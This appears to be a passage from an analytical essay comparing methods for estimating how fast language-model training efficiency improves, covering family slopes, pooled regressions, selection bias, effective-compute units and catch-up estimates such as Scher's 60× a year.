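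The second premise, a shared slope, is harder to defend, mainly because of LLaMA 3.1. Ho and colleagues cannot explain why its slope is so low. As far as they know, Meta didn't distil the smaller models, which would be an obvious cause. They are more suspicious of this family's results but keep it because they have no strong reason to leave it out. Without it, the average slope would be 0.19 and the central gain about 4.

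One possible explanation is that the largest model in the family, with 405 billion parameters, used its compute inefficiently. Its score would then be low for its compute, which would flatten the line at the top of the range. A commenter on Scher's post said many people believe that a great deal of compute made up for inefficient algorithms in this model. Scher replied that the model looked right on trend in his own data, which use a different index. The explanation is plausible but far from established.

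The balance between model size and training data might also affect a family's slope, though it probably doesn't explain this case. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) restates the finding that compute is used most efficiently when size and data grow in proportion. Developers often train the small models in a family on far more text than this rule implies, because a small, heavily trained model is cheap to run. Adding parameters then improves the balance as well as adding compute, so scores rise more than they would from the extra compute alone. This makes the slope too steep, whereas LLaMA 3.1's is unusually shallow.

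Averaging the slopes is reasonable if the families share one true slope and the differences are noise. Cai and colleagues build their model on this assumption, as *Sloth* does. Truong and colleagues instead give each model its own slope and intercept. If slopes vary that much, the average slope of 0.168 describes a recipe that nobody used, and the separate results for each family are more informative than the central one.

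The result also depends on whether the slopes or the gains are averaged. Ho and colleagues average the slopes and then exponentiate, which gives a gain of about 6. Averaging the three published gains gives nearly 10, and their geometric mean is about 7. The gain rises faster and faster as the slope falls, so LLaMA 3.1 affects an average of gains far more than an average of slopes. For the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the average slope gives a compute ratio of about 520, while the average of the three ratios is almost 2,300.

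Two other results in the paper offer a rough check on the average slope, because neither uses a reference family. Ho and colleagues looked for models that reached similar scores with less and less compute, and found a median reduction of about tenfold a year. Among models with similar training compute, they found that the best scores rose by a median of about 0.4 points a year. If both medians described the same progress, the slope would be 0.4/ln 10, or about 0.17, which is very close to 0.168. Some of this agreement is probably luck, because the individual results range from 2-fold to 400-fold for the compute reductions and from 0.1 to 1.6 points for the score gains. Still, the agreement is weak evidence against treating 0.12 as the typical slope.

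Ho has raised his figure since the paper. In February 2026 his best guess was a gain of about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, counting all training compute, including the later stages that turn a raw model into a reasoning model or assistant. Public data on the compute for those stages are scarce, so this is a judgement based on several kinds of evidence, not a new estimate of the slope.

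### The missing newer families

The newest of these reference families, Qwen 2.5, dates from 2024. Nobody appears to have published a slope on this index for later open families such as Qwen3. The old slopes also don't transfer exactly to the current ECI. Multiplying them by about 24 converts them roughly, giving an average of 4.0 ECI points per unit of log compute, but that factor comes from two models much stronger than most members of the reference families. Epoch AI has also changed how it fits the index, so it would be better to re-estimate the slopes from current scores.

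Part of the difficulty is a shortage of scores for small models, which affect the slope as much as large ones do. In a discussion under Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a member of the organisation says it tends to prioritise evaluating frontier models, so its coverage of smaller ones is patchier. The current rules also require a model to have at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, and a small model that fails nearly every question on the newer, harder tests may not qualify.

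Much of the necessary data already exists. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) combined existing results for about 5,000 checkpoints with new evaluations of 2,000 more, covering 2022 to 2026 and six benchmarks. They wanted to know what accuracy a developer can expect from a given compute budget, so they estimated the upper edge of performance across all models instead of a slope for each family. New evaluations can also be small. After a one-time calibration, Truong and colleagues needed only 50 questions per benchmark to estimate how a model scales.

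Analysts who accept a common slope can also use families too small to fit alone. They can estimate the slope from many families at once, giving each its own intercept. Even a family with two models then contributes, and models are still compared within recipes. Cai and colleagues prove that estimates from their version of this approach converge on the true values as the number of families grows, even if no family gets any larger. This approach would use far more of the available data than an average over three families, but it could not show whether the families share a slope.

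Fitting the larger new families separately would help decide whether LLaMA 3.1 belongs in the reference. If they too have slopes near 0.12, LLaMA 3.1 is probably an early example of how newer recipes scale, and the average of 0.168 combines recipes that scale differently. If their slopes are closer to 0.18, the case for dropping LLaMA 3.1 would be much stronger.

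## A pool of models as the reference

A single model family gives an uncertain slope because it contains so few models. Using every model with a compute estimate provides far more data, but those models come from many developers and several years, and their recipes differ. The simplest option is to ignore the differences and fit a single line. Analysts can also add a term for the release date, so that the line can rise over time, or treat one period as the baseline and measure how far models from other periods lie above it. On the same index, a single line gives a yearly efficiency gain of about 3, while a line with a date term gives about 20.

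### One line through every model

Ho and colleagues report both results in an appendix. Their single line has a slope of 0.22 (95% interval 0.19 to 0.24), compared with the family average of 0.168. With that slope, the intercepts of frontier models rise by 0.21 points a year, an efficiency gain of 2.7× a year (1.1 to 6.5). They also tracked the models with the highest intercepts at each date instead of the highest scores, so that a small model with an excellent recipe counts. Those intercepts rise by 0.27 points a year, a gain of 3.5× (2.6 to 4.8).

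The interval for the slope is narrow, but this slope doesn't measure the effect of compute alone. Suppose each model's score is *k* ln *F* + *b*, where *b* depends on its recipe. A least-squares line through the pool then has the slope

$$k_{\text{pool}} = k+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ln F,\,b)}{\mathrm{Var}(\ln F)}$$

The second term is the average rise in recipe quality per unit of log compute, and it is positive because the larger models in the pool also tend to be newer. The pooled slope exceeds the family average by about 0.05. If recipes improve by 0.3 points a year, a model with ten times as much compute would need to be only about five months newer on average to explain this difference.

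The link is modest because developers kept releasing small models alongside the large ones. A pool of only record-setting models would bias the estimate much more. Each year, frontier scores rose by 0.55 points and compute grew about 4.5-fold, so the line through those models would have a slope of about 0.37, and the calculated efficiency gain would be exactly 1×, meaning no gain. The calculation would attribute all the progress from better training recipes to compute. With the full pool, it attributes only part of that progress to compute, so 2.7× is probably too low, as Ho and colleagues expect.

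### Adding the release date

The obvious remedy is to let the line move with time. Up to a constant, the regression is

$$S = k\ln F + r\,t$$

where *t* is the release date in years and *r* is the number of points that better recipes add each year. The compute needed for a fixed score then falls by a factor of exp(*r*/*k*) a year. Ho and colleagues estimate *r* at 0.37 (0.29 to 0.46) and the yearly gain at about 20× (7 to 40). These two figures imply a slope of about 0.12, little more than half the pooled slope.

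The next table compares the two pooled results with the result from model families. The points from compute are calculated by multiplying the slope by the logarithm of 4.5. The gains and the points from recipes are published figures.

| Method | Slope *k* | Points a year from more compute | Points a year from better recipes | Sum | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line, no dates | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 2.7 |
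| Average of model families | 0.168 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 6 |
| One line with a date term | about 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 20 |

The family row has to add up to 0.55, because the figure of 4.5 comes from it. The other two rows come very close without that constraint. (The match for the date-term regression is partly luck, since it doesn't single out frontier models.) The methods therefore give similar estimates of how fast scores rose, but they differ in how much of the rise they attribute to compute, and exponentiating those differences gives a range from 2.7 to 20.

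The data give little information about this division when compute and dates rise together. If every model lay exactly on a trend of 4.5-fold growth a year, any slope and date term with 1.5*k* + *r* = 0.55 would fit equally well. Only models off the trend, such as small models released late, can separate the two effects. A correlation of 0.9 between log compute and date would make the slope's standard error 2.3 times as large as with no correlation. Ho and colleagues acknowledge the problem and use this regression only as a check on their main result. They consider the two results broadly similar, which overstates the agreement between 6 and 20, although the ranges overlap.

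### When developers choose compute to suit their recipes

A date term doesn't account for differences between developers at the same date, and these can bias the result however many models the pool contains. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, works out the direction of this bias for Ho's earlier paper (2024), which modelled prediction error instead of benchmark scores. The argument applies to almost any estimate that relies on existing models.

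Developers decide how much compute to use after small experiments have shown them how good their algorithms are. Compute may therefore be correlated with the quality of the algorithms, either positively or negatively. Firms with the most resources may also have the best engineers, which would make the correlation positive. But a firm with much better algorithms may not need a huge training run to release the leading model, and its weaker rivals may have to compensate with more compute, which would make the correlation negative.

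Whitfill proves that, under mild conditions, a positive correlation makes progress look too slow and a negative one makes it look too fast. The proof concerns the size of the training dataset, but the algebra carries over to scores and compute. Let ρ be the rise in log efficiency that goes with each unit of log compute among models of the same date. The regression then gives a slope of *k*(1 + ρ) instead of *k*. If the true yearly gain is *G* and compute grows by a factor *g* a year, the estimated gain is

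$$\hat G=\frac{(G\,g)^{1/(1+\rho)}}{g}$$

This distortion is the same as that from any other proportional error in the slope, and even a little selection matters. Suppose the true gain is 6 and compute grows 4.5-fold. The estimate is 2.8 if developers with ten times as much compute have recipes that are twice as efficient (ρ = 0.3), and 18 if their recipes are 1.8 times less efficient (ρ = −0.25). Selection of this size in either direction could therefore explain almost the whole range in the table.

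Whitfill also ran simulations with the dataset sizes and release dates from the 2024 paper and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The regression gave 16.5% a year when the correlation between dataset size and the unobserved part of algorithm quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much quality is assumed to vary between developers, and Whitfill warns against taking them too seriously.

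There is some evidence on the sign. Experiments that hold algorithms fixed put the exponent for data at around 0.37, while the 2024 paper estimated it at around 0.04. An exponent nine times too small makes progress look about nine times too fast, which is the source of Whitfill's ninefold figure. That figure is preliminary because the two kinds of study differ in many other ways, and the 2024 paper attributed the gap to the scale of the models in its dataset.

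On the capability index, the date-term slope of 0.12 is also below the family average. Distillation could cause this, but LLaMA 3.1 has the same slope, so 0.12 could be correct.

Whitfill suggests running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random or, if that isn't possible, using an event that changed developers' compute without affecting their algorithms. A late chip delivery might be such an event. Nobody seems to have found a good example yet, and the slopes within model families remain the closest substitute for an experiment.

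### One period as the baseline

By using a date term in their regression, Ho and colleagues also assume that recipes improve at a steady pace. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, avoid this assumption by dividing their data into three periods and estimating a separate level for each. They also estimate a level for each major developer, which addresses part of Whitfill's objection but doesn't account for differences between models from the same developer.

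Their data cover 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measure performance on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, so their results concern one benchmark and not a capability index. For a model with score *y* (corrected for guessing) and training compute *c*, the regression is

$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y}=\beta_0+\beta\log_{10}c+\delta_t+\nu_j+\varepsilon$$

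The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. The slope β is the rise in log-odds for each tenfold increase in compute, δ is the effect of the release period, ν is the effect of the developer, and ε is the remainder specific to the individual model. δ is zero for the baseline period, October 2022 to September 2023, and ν is zero for the baseline group of small developers. The reference is therefore a typical model that a small developer released in the first year of the data.

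To turn a period effect into a compute multiplier, take a later model with compute *c*. The period raises its log-odds by δ. A baseline model from the same developer could make up the difference with *M* times as much compute, which would raise its log-odds by β log₁₀ *M*. Setting the two equal gives

$$M = 10^{\,\delta/\beta}$$

For the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, δ is 0.692 and β is 0.789, so *M* is 7.5. Matching a late-2024 model with an early-2023 recipe would have taken 7.5 times as much compute. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so this comes to roughly 3.5× a year.

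That yearly figure is a little misleading, though. The effect for the middle period, October 2023 to June 2024, is 0.702, which gives a multiplier of 7.8. All of the measured progress came between the first and second of the three periods. A regression with a steady date term would have spread it evenly over the whole time span.

The figure of 7.5 doesn't capture all the progress in recipes either. It covers only the gains that developers shared, because any lasting advantage of a particular developer is counted in ν. Mertens and colleagues also left out reasoning models because they had no data on how much compute these models use when answering. On MATH Level 5, a test of difficult competition mathematics, the shared gain over the same period was 11-fold.

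### Large and small models in the pool

Mertens and colleagues repeated the regression for ten major developers, and for the smaller and larger halves of those developers' models by compute. The gains below follow from their published coefficients. Standard errors are in brackets. The last column shows the range of the gain when its logarithm is moved one standard error each way. This range ignores any correlation between the errors in δ and β, so it is only a rough guide.

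| Sample | Models | Slope β | Last-period effect δ | Gain *M* | One standard error either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 809 | 0.789 (0.192) | 0.692 (0.128) | 7.5 | 4 to 14 |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.885 (0.142) | 0.307 (0.230) | 2.2 | 1.2 to 4.1 |
| Major developers, smaller models | 61 | 1.096 (0.240) | 0.257 (0.468) | 1.7 | 0.6 to 4.6 |
| Major developers, larger models | 61 | 0.467 (0.116) | 0.799 (0.271) | 51 | 10 to 270 |

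On the same test and over the same period, the estimated efficiency gain ranges from 1.7 to 51 depending on the choice of pool. For the major developers' smaller models, the data do not rule out a decline in efficiency. The larger models clearly became more efficient, but how much is very uncertain.

Much of the gain of 51 for larger models comes from their shallower slope. Their period effect, 0.799, is not far above the 0.692 for all models. Combined with the slope for all models, it would give a gain of about 10, but with the larger models' slope of 0.467 it gives 51. The shallow slope might reflect how large models really scale, or it could come from errors in the data. The compute figures for many large proprietary models are estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, and random errors in compute flatten a regression line. Dropping the models with these estimates left the main patterns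 for the whole pool unchanged.

The table is not enough to conclude that newer recipes help large models more. Mertens and colleagues tested a related possibility, that the slope became steeper over time. It was 0.64 in the first period, 0.77 in the second and 0.80 in the third, but neither increase over the first period was statistically significant. The increase from the first period to the third was 0.16 with a standard error of 0.19, so the data are compatible with no change and also with a slope that nearly doubled.

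Comparing only the frontier models of the first and last periods makes efficiency appear to fall, even though the shared gain over that time was 7.5-fold. Llama 2 70B had the best score in the first period, 30.2%, and GPT-4.5 had the best in the last, 84.6%. The difference in log-odds is 2.5, which corresponds to about 1,700 times as much compute on the slope for all models. But Mertens and colleagues put the actual growth in compute between the two models at nearly 5,000-fold, so GPT-4.5's multiplier is only about a third of Llama 2 70B's. The decline disappears if the outside estimate of GPT-4.5's compute is three times too high.

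### Changing the baseline developer

The developer effects convert into multipliers in the same way as the period effects. Microsoft's effect of 1.407 gives a multiplier of about 61 relative to small developers, and DeepSeek's effect of 0.282 gives 2.3. These numbers depend on the baseline group as well as on the company.

Suppose Meta is the baseline instead. Its own effect becomes zero, and every other developer's effect falls by Meta's old value of 0.535. The new multiplier for developer *j* is

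$$M'_j = 10^{(\nu_j-\nu_{\text{Meta}})/\beta}=\frac{M_j}{M_{\text{Meta}}}$$

All the multipliers shrink by the same factor, 4.8.

| Developer | Multiplier relative to small developers | Multiplier relative to Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Small developers | 1 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 0.48 |
| Meta | 4.8 | 1 |
| Google | 6.2 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 2.2 |
| Microsoft | 61 | 13 |

Microsoft is about 27 times as efficient as DeepSeek in either column. The ratio between periods doesn't depend on the baseline either. If the last period were the baseline, the first would have a multiplier of 0.13, and the ratio between them would still be 7.5. These ratios stay the same because the regression uses one slope for all developers and periods.

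The ratios are also less certain than they look. OpenAI's effect of 0.805 has a standard error of 0.692, so the data do not establish that OpenAI was more efficient than the small developers. The statistical evidence for Microsoft's lead is much stronger, but much of that lead may come from the synthetic data used to train the Phi models, since their compute totals exclude the compute used to generate it.

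### How well an old reference fits newer models

A one-period reference is most useful if its relation between compute and score still holds for models released later. When it doesn't, the gap between the old line and the new models is the progress the analyst wants to measure. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the relation holds with their upper-edge curve, which 98% of models with a given amount of compute should score below. They count only the compute used to pretrain the base model, so improvements in post-training can raise a model's score without raising its compute.

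They divided leaderboard results into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the others covering one quarter each. They then fitted the curve to each of the first three periods and checked it against the following period. On four of their six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH Level 5, and to a lesser extent on the instruction-following test IFEval, too many new models beat the curve fitted to the earliest period.

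This agrees well with Mertens and colleagues' period effects, which show no shared progress on MMLU-Pro after mid-2024. The agreement isn't independent confirmation, because both groups took most of their scores from the same Hugging Face leaderboard. Even so, it suggests that a mid-2024 reference would have shown little or no efficiency gain on MMLU-Pro over the following three quarters, but a gain in mathematics.

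The test is not very sensitive for this purpose. An error of two percentage points means that up to 4% of new models beat the curve, double the intended 2%. A small shift in scores can also correspond to a fair amount of compute. On Mertens and colleagues' slope, a rise of three percentage points on MMLU-Pro from a score near 50% corresponds to about 1.4 times as much compute. Zhang and colleagues checked each curve only within the range of compute that both periods covered, so the results don't show whether an old curve can be extended to much larger models.

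Zhang and colleagues later checked the old curves over a longer period, using their own evaluations of open models released between April 2024 and March 2026. The curves still lay above the best new scores on most benchmarks, and the main exceptions were again in mathematics. There, the best scores at a given level of compute rose mostly among models with a lot of compute, with little sign of improvement among smaller ones, so a single multiplier for all sizes would summarize the change poorly.

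Small models improved even though scores at a given amount of compute were stable. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best attainable MMLU-Pro score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 15% to 52% between the earliest and latest dates in their data. Developers can raise the score of a model that size by training it on more text, which adds compute without adding parameters.

### Compute in 2020 FLOP

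Forecasters were using a single year as the reference well before capability indices existed. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution's. Because the compute required would fall as algorithms improved, Cotra estimated how much compute training would take with 2020 algorithms and treated later progress separately. For the hypotheses that scale up existing neural networks, the median estimates ran from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, depending on how much experience the model would need for each training example.

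*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) turned this into a running measure, effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by software quality. The unit is again the 2020 FLOP. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, AI could perform 20% of cognitive tasks after training with 10³² of these units, and 100% with 10³⁶.

Changing the base year would rescale both thresholds. If algorithms improved tenfold between 2020 and 2025, the thresholds in 2025 FLOP would be 10³¹ and 10³⁵, and they would still differ by a factor of 10,000. This is the case of parallel lines again, because Davidson assumes that better software multiplies compute by the same factor at every scale.

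The exchange rate between years is much less settled than the notation suggests. As an illustration, Davidson says one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software, a gain of about 1.6× a year. The best-guess scenario used a lower rate, with software doubling every two and a half years, or about 1.3× a year. At Ho and colleagues' central rate of 6× a year, one 2025 FLOP would be worth nearly 8,000 from 2020. Their estimate mostly reflects the years after 2022 and includes better data, so extending it back to 2020 is questionable, but even at 2.7× a year, one 2025 FLOP would be worth more than 140 from 2020.

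"2020 algorithms" is also a looser reference than a model family. Davidson's definition gives experts from 2020 roughly two to five years to experiment with the larger amount of compute and design a training run for it. Nobody has trained such a model, so there are no scores to fit a line to. The 10³⁶ figure is a judgement about a hypothetical training recipe, and converting a current model's index score into 2020 FLOP would also require assuming how that recipe scales.

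More recent forecasting models have kept the general method. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson's model and *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI automation and the economy, both adopt Cotra's way of setting the compute requirement and multiply software efficiency by training compute. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* derives its compute requirement differently but also combines it with projected algorithmic progress. Epoch AI has since defined effective compute as the efficiency gain multiplied by training compute, without specifying a year.

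Leaving out the year is harmless as long as the requirement and the available compute are in the same unit. If a forecaster takes the requirement in 2020 FLOP from one source and effective compute in 2023 FLOP from another, the units differ by a factor of 20 at a gain of 2.7× a year, and by a factor of more than 200 at 6× a year.

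## The frontier as the reference

When the current frontier is the reference, a score's equivalent compute is the training compute that today's leading recipe would need to reach it. Developers still use this unit, whereas a reference fixed in 2020 becomes less like the models they train with every year. The drawback is that the unit changes whenever a new model takes the lead.

### One model and a borrowed slope

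Take the model with the highest score on a given date, and call its score *S*_f and its training compute *F*_f. The frontier reference for that date is the line with slope *k* through this model. A model *m* with score *S*ₘ and compute *F*ₘ then has the multiplier

$$M=\frac{F_f}{F_m}\exp\!\left(\frac{S_m-S_f}{k}\right)$$

Both factors equal one for the frontier model, so its multiplier is one regardless of the slope or the quality of its recipe. Models with less efficient recipes, including most older models, have multipliers below one.

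A single reference model fixes the height of the line relating capability scores to training compute but not its slope, which outsiders usually have to take from older model families. The slope matters unless the model being converted has the same score as the reference model.

Grok 4 and GPT-5 come close to that case. The multiplier of five for GPT-5 relative to Grok 4 treats their scores as equal, but GPT-5 scored 2.65 and Grok 4 scored 2.51. On the average family slope of 0.168, the 0.14-point gap corresponds to a factor of 2.3 in compute, which raises GPT-5's multiplier to about 11.5. LLaMA 2's slope gives 10 and LLaMA 3.1's gives 16. Grok 4 also tied with o3, and if an analyst picked o3 as the frontier model, the multiplier would depend on o3's compute instead.

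Old references have to be extrapolated up to scores that no model in the family ever reached, whereas a frontier reference mostly has to be extrapolated down to lower scores, which is easier to check. A developer who wants to know how much compute it would take to match GPT-4's score today can train a fairly small model with the current recipe and test it.

Each new record-holder, however, makes every published multiplier out of date. Suppose recipes improve exactly sixfold a year and all have the same slope.

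| Recipe from | Relative to 2024 frontier | Relative to 2025 frontier | Relative to 2026 frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.17 | 0.028 | 0.0046 |
| 2024 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.028 |
| 2025 | 6 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 2026 | 36 | 6 | 1 |

Every column shows the same sixfold yearly gain. A chart that plotted each year's leader using its own release date as the reference would show only the diagonal entries, which all equal 1, so it would be flat whether or not recipes had improved. To measure growth, an analyst has to choose one date and restate all the other figures relative to it.

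Even a narrow lead noticeably changes the multipliers. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the ECI with 166 in mid-September 2026, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. At roughly 4.0 ECI points per unit of log compute, two points correspond to a factor of about 1.6 in compute. If the two models used equal compute, replacing Fable 5.1 with Astra as the reference would divide every multiplier by about 1.6.

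### Which later models to follow

The set of models to compare with the reference is a separate choice. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of 6× a year follows the models with the highest scores. With the same average slope, they got about 9× a year for the models with the highest intercepts, which they call the frontier of algorithmic quality. The estimates ranged from 3× to 40×.

| Source of the slope | Yearly gain, highest-scoring models | Yearly gain, models with the best recipes |
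|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 5× [2, 10] | 8× [6, 10] |
| LLaMA 2 | 4× [1, 10] | 4× [3, 6] |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 20× [7, 50] | 30× [20, 40] |

The highest-scoring models can differ from the most compute-efficient ones because a model can take the lead simply by using more training compute. Grok 4 is among the highest-scoring models, but GPT-5 soon matched it with far less compute, so Grok 4's training recipe can't have been the best available for long.

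The reference can still affect which models have the best recipes. For example, an invented large model scores 2.5 with 10²⁶ FLOP, and an invented small one scores 1.9 with 10²⁴ FLOP. Their intercepts are equal at a slope of 0.13. The large model therefore has the better recipe with LLaMA 3.1's slope of 0.12, but the small one does with LLaMA's slope of 0.18. The slope doesn't affect which models score highest.

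The estimates in the last column are less reliable than their narrower intervals suggest. The best intercept so far can only rise, so a straight line fits it closely, whereas the score leader's intercept falls whenever a compute-heavy model takes the lead. The models that set a new best intercept also tend to be ones whose compute has been underestimated.

The 6× figure is more relevant for forecasting what leading developers will release, because it is based on the recipes they used at the frontier. The 9× figure is closer to what a developer could achieve with the best existing recipe, provided that recipe works as well at a larger scale.

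### Catching up with the first model

Analysts can avoid the slope by choosing a fixed score. They find the first model to reach it, then look for later models that reach it with less compute than any before them. The first model is the reference, and a later model's multiplier is the reference's compute divided by its own. Scher calls the resulting rate catch-up progress.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) made an early estimate of this kind using AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. It found that by 2019 developers could match AlexNet's performance with 44 times less compute, an improvement of about 1.7× a year. But AlexNet had been trained for longer than necessary. If its training had stopped after 62 passes through the data, the gain would have been 30-fold, so about a third of the measured saving came from removing AlexNet's excess training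 rather than from later inventions.

The shorter the period, the more a poor starting model matters. If a later model reaches the score after Δ*t* years, the yearly rate is

$$\left(\frac{F_{\text{first}}}{F_{\text{later}}}\right)^{1/\Delta t}$$

Over AlexNet's seven years, the unnecessary training raised the yearly rate only from about 1.6× to 1.7×. But converting a one-month change to a yearly rate raises it to the 12th power. Ho and colleagues warn that a careless analyst could read the fivefold step from Grok 4 to GPT-5 as an improvement of 5¹²×, or about 240 million×, a year.

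(Mertens and colleagues' 7.5-fold gain also refers to the compute for a fixed score, but it comes from a regression over many models, so no single starting model determines it.)

### Scher's 60× a year

The fastest prominent estimate of algorithmic progress comes from Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025. Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models from 2023 to 2025. For each of 13 score levels, Scher selected the models that reached or exceeded that level with less compute than any earlier model that had done so. Scher then fitted a line to the logarithm of these models' compute over time for 12 of the levels, because the other had only one such model.

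| Score level | Models on the line | Orders of magnitude a year | Yearly reduction in compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 1.20 | 16× | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 1.85 | 70× | 5 |
| 15 | 6 | 1.04 | 11× | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.93 | 9× | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | 2.32 | 210× | 9 |
| 30 | 5 | 1.22 | 17× | 8 |
| 35 | 5 | 1.41 | 26× | 8 |
| 40 | 6 | 1.22 | 16× | 8 |
| 45 | 6 | 4.48 | 30,000× | 8 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.32 | 2× | 0 |
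| 55 | 2 | 1.05 | 11× | 0 |
| 60 | 2 | 0.75 | 6× | 0 |

Scher set the weights by judging how much each level's line should count. The weighted mean is 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or about 60×. The unweighted median of the 12 slopes is 1.21 orders of magnitude a year, or 16×.

Scher checked the faster figure against two Alibaba models. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B surpassed it with 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, an 11-fold reduction. At the weighted-mean rate, a reduction of that size should take 7.1 months. The comparison shows that progress this fast does occur, but the newer model is a reasoning model and generated about seven times as many tokens to complete the same index, so some of the reduction in training compute required more compute when running the model.

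The commenter who doubted the efficiency of Llama 3.1-405B had the same doubts about Grok 3, and objected that the result depended mainly on these two models. Llama was the first model in the data to reach level 25 and Grok 3 was the first to reach level 45, and both levels have very steep lines. The commenter proposed reporting one rate for catching up with Llama or Grok and another for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini, because a combined figure didn't describe either group.

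Scher replied that levels 30, 35 and 40 include neither model and still give between 16× and 26× a year. Llama was not the most influential model on its own line. With both models removed, the weighted mean fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The commenter accepted that the original claim was wrong, but thought the mean had fallen a lot for the removal of two models, and preferred the median.

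The median does seem the better summary. Even without Grok 3, the level of 45 gives more than 3,000× a year, which is hard to believe as a rate of invention. Leaving out that level and keeping Scher's other weights lowers the mean from 57× to about 25×.

Scher's example of this problem is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out about a week after Grok 3 and reached the same level with far less compute. It is implausible that algorithms improved tenfold in that week. OpenAI's o1 might have reached the level earlier and with less compute than Grok 3, but Scher left it out because it had no good compute estimate. Missing models also cause problems at the bottom of the scale. GPT-4, which scores 21.5, is the first model on the lines for scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20, although models trained with less compute had probably passed the lowest of these earlier.

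The choice of compute estimates changes the median more than the weighted mean. Using every estimate, however rough, instead of only the most reliable ones raises the median from 13× to 70× and the weighted mean from 47× to 55×. The full set includes Grok 4, and the levels from 50 upward then give rates of at least 100 million× a year. Scher gave those levels no weight, which is the only reason they don't affect the weighted mean.

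Errors in compute estimates don't cancel in this method. An underestimate can put a model on the line, while an overestimate usually just removes it from consideration. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200× because the database had wrong figures for a couple of models. The method can also never show that efficiency fell, because each model on a line used less compute than the one before it.

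Scher's overall estimate, which also drew on other studies, was 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. The commenter thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks, but agreed that the older figure of 3× was too low for catch-up. Their forecasts of the compute needed to reach one score were close. Scher expected it to fall 20-fold over the year to September 2026, and the commenter expected about 13-fold.

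### The same method on the Rosetta Stone index

Ho and colleagues had tried nearly the same method as a check on their main result. They used score bands 0.3 points wide, started from the first model in each band, and required at least three models with successively lower training compute before fitting a line.

| Band of scores | Yearly reduction in compute |
|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.1 | 5× |
| 0.9 to 1.2 | 3× |
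| 1.2 to 1.5 | 400× |
| 1.3 to 1.6 | 300× |
| 1.4 to 1.7 | 10× |
| 1.7 to 2.0 | 40× |
| 1.8 to 2.1 | 20× |
| 1.9 to 2.2 | 10× |
| 2.0 to 2.3 | 2× |
| 2.1 to 2.4 | 2× |

The median of 10× is somewhat below Scher's 16×. The ten results are not fully independent, because neighbouring bands overlap. For example, the two highest rates come from bands that share two-thirds of their range, so the same few models may account for both.

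The width of the bands also introduces error. On the average slope, 0.3 points correspond to a factor of six in compute, so a model at the bottom of a band could need only a sixth of the compute of one at the top, even with the same recipe. This sixfold difference is as large as a year's gain by the group's main estimate. Narrower bands would reduce the error but leave too few models to fit a line. Scher's levels have no upper limit, so a model that far exceeds a level still counts, and its lead over the level isn't measured.

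Ho and colleagues put these results in an appendix because they consider them less reliable. Scher found this unconvincing, since the main analysis takes its slope from only 12 models in three families. The commenter replied that the results seemed unreliable mainly because they varied widely with choices that should matter little. Both criticisms are fair, because the main method depends on a poorly known slope and catch-up estimates depend on which model happened to come first.

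### Why followers move faster

Even a perfect catch-up estimate would differ from the rate at which the frontier's own recipes improve, because followers know the score is attainable and may know how the leader attained it. They can also train on the leader's outputs. Scher counts distilled models on the grounds that developers will use existing models to train new ones anyway.

Using the frontier as the reference is reasonable for predicting how soon others can reproduce a capability, but it is a poor guide to how far a leader can go with a given amount of compute. As Epoch AI points out, if the largest model so far took 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can reduce the compute needed to copy its capabilities, but it doesn't let anyone use another 10²⁵ FLOP to get beyond them. Multiplying the growth of frontier compute by a catch-up rate would count efficiency gains that are available only to followers.

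A different starting point can give a much slower rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and did far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Epoch AI converted that improvement into compute using the scores of GPT models without reasoning, and estimated a rate of 2× to 5× a year. This is only one pair of models on one test, but both used about the same amount of compute, so a wasteful first model cannot explain the gain.

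### Chained references

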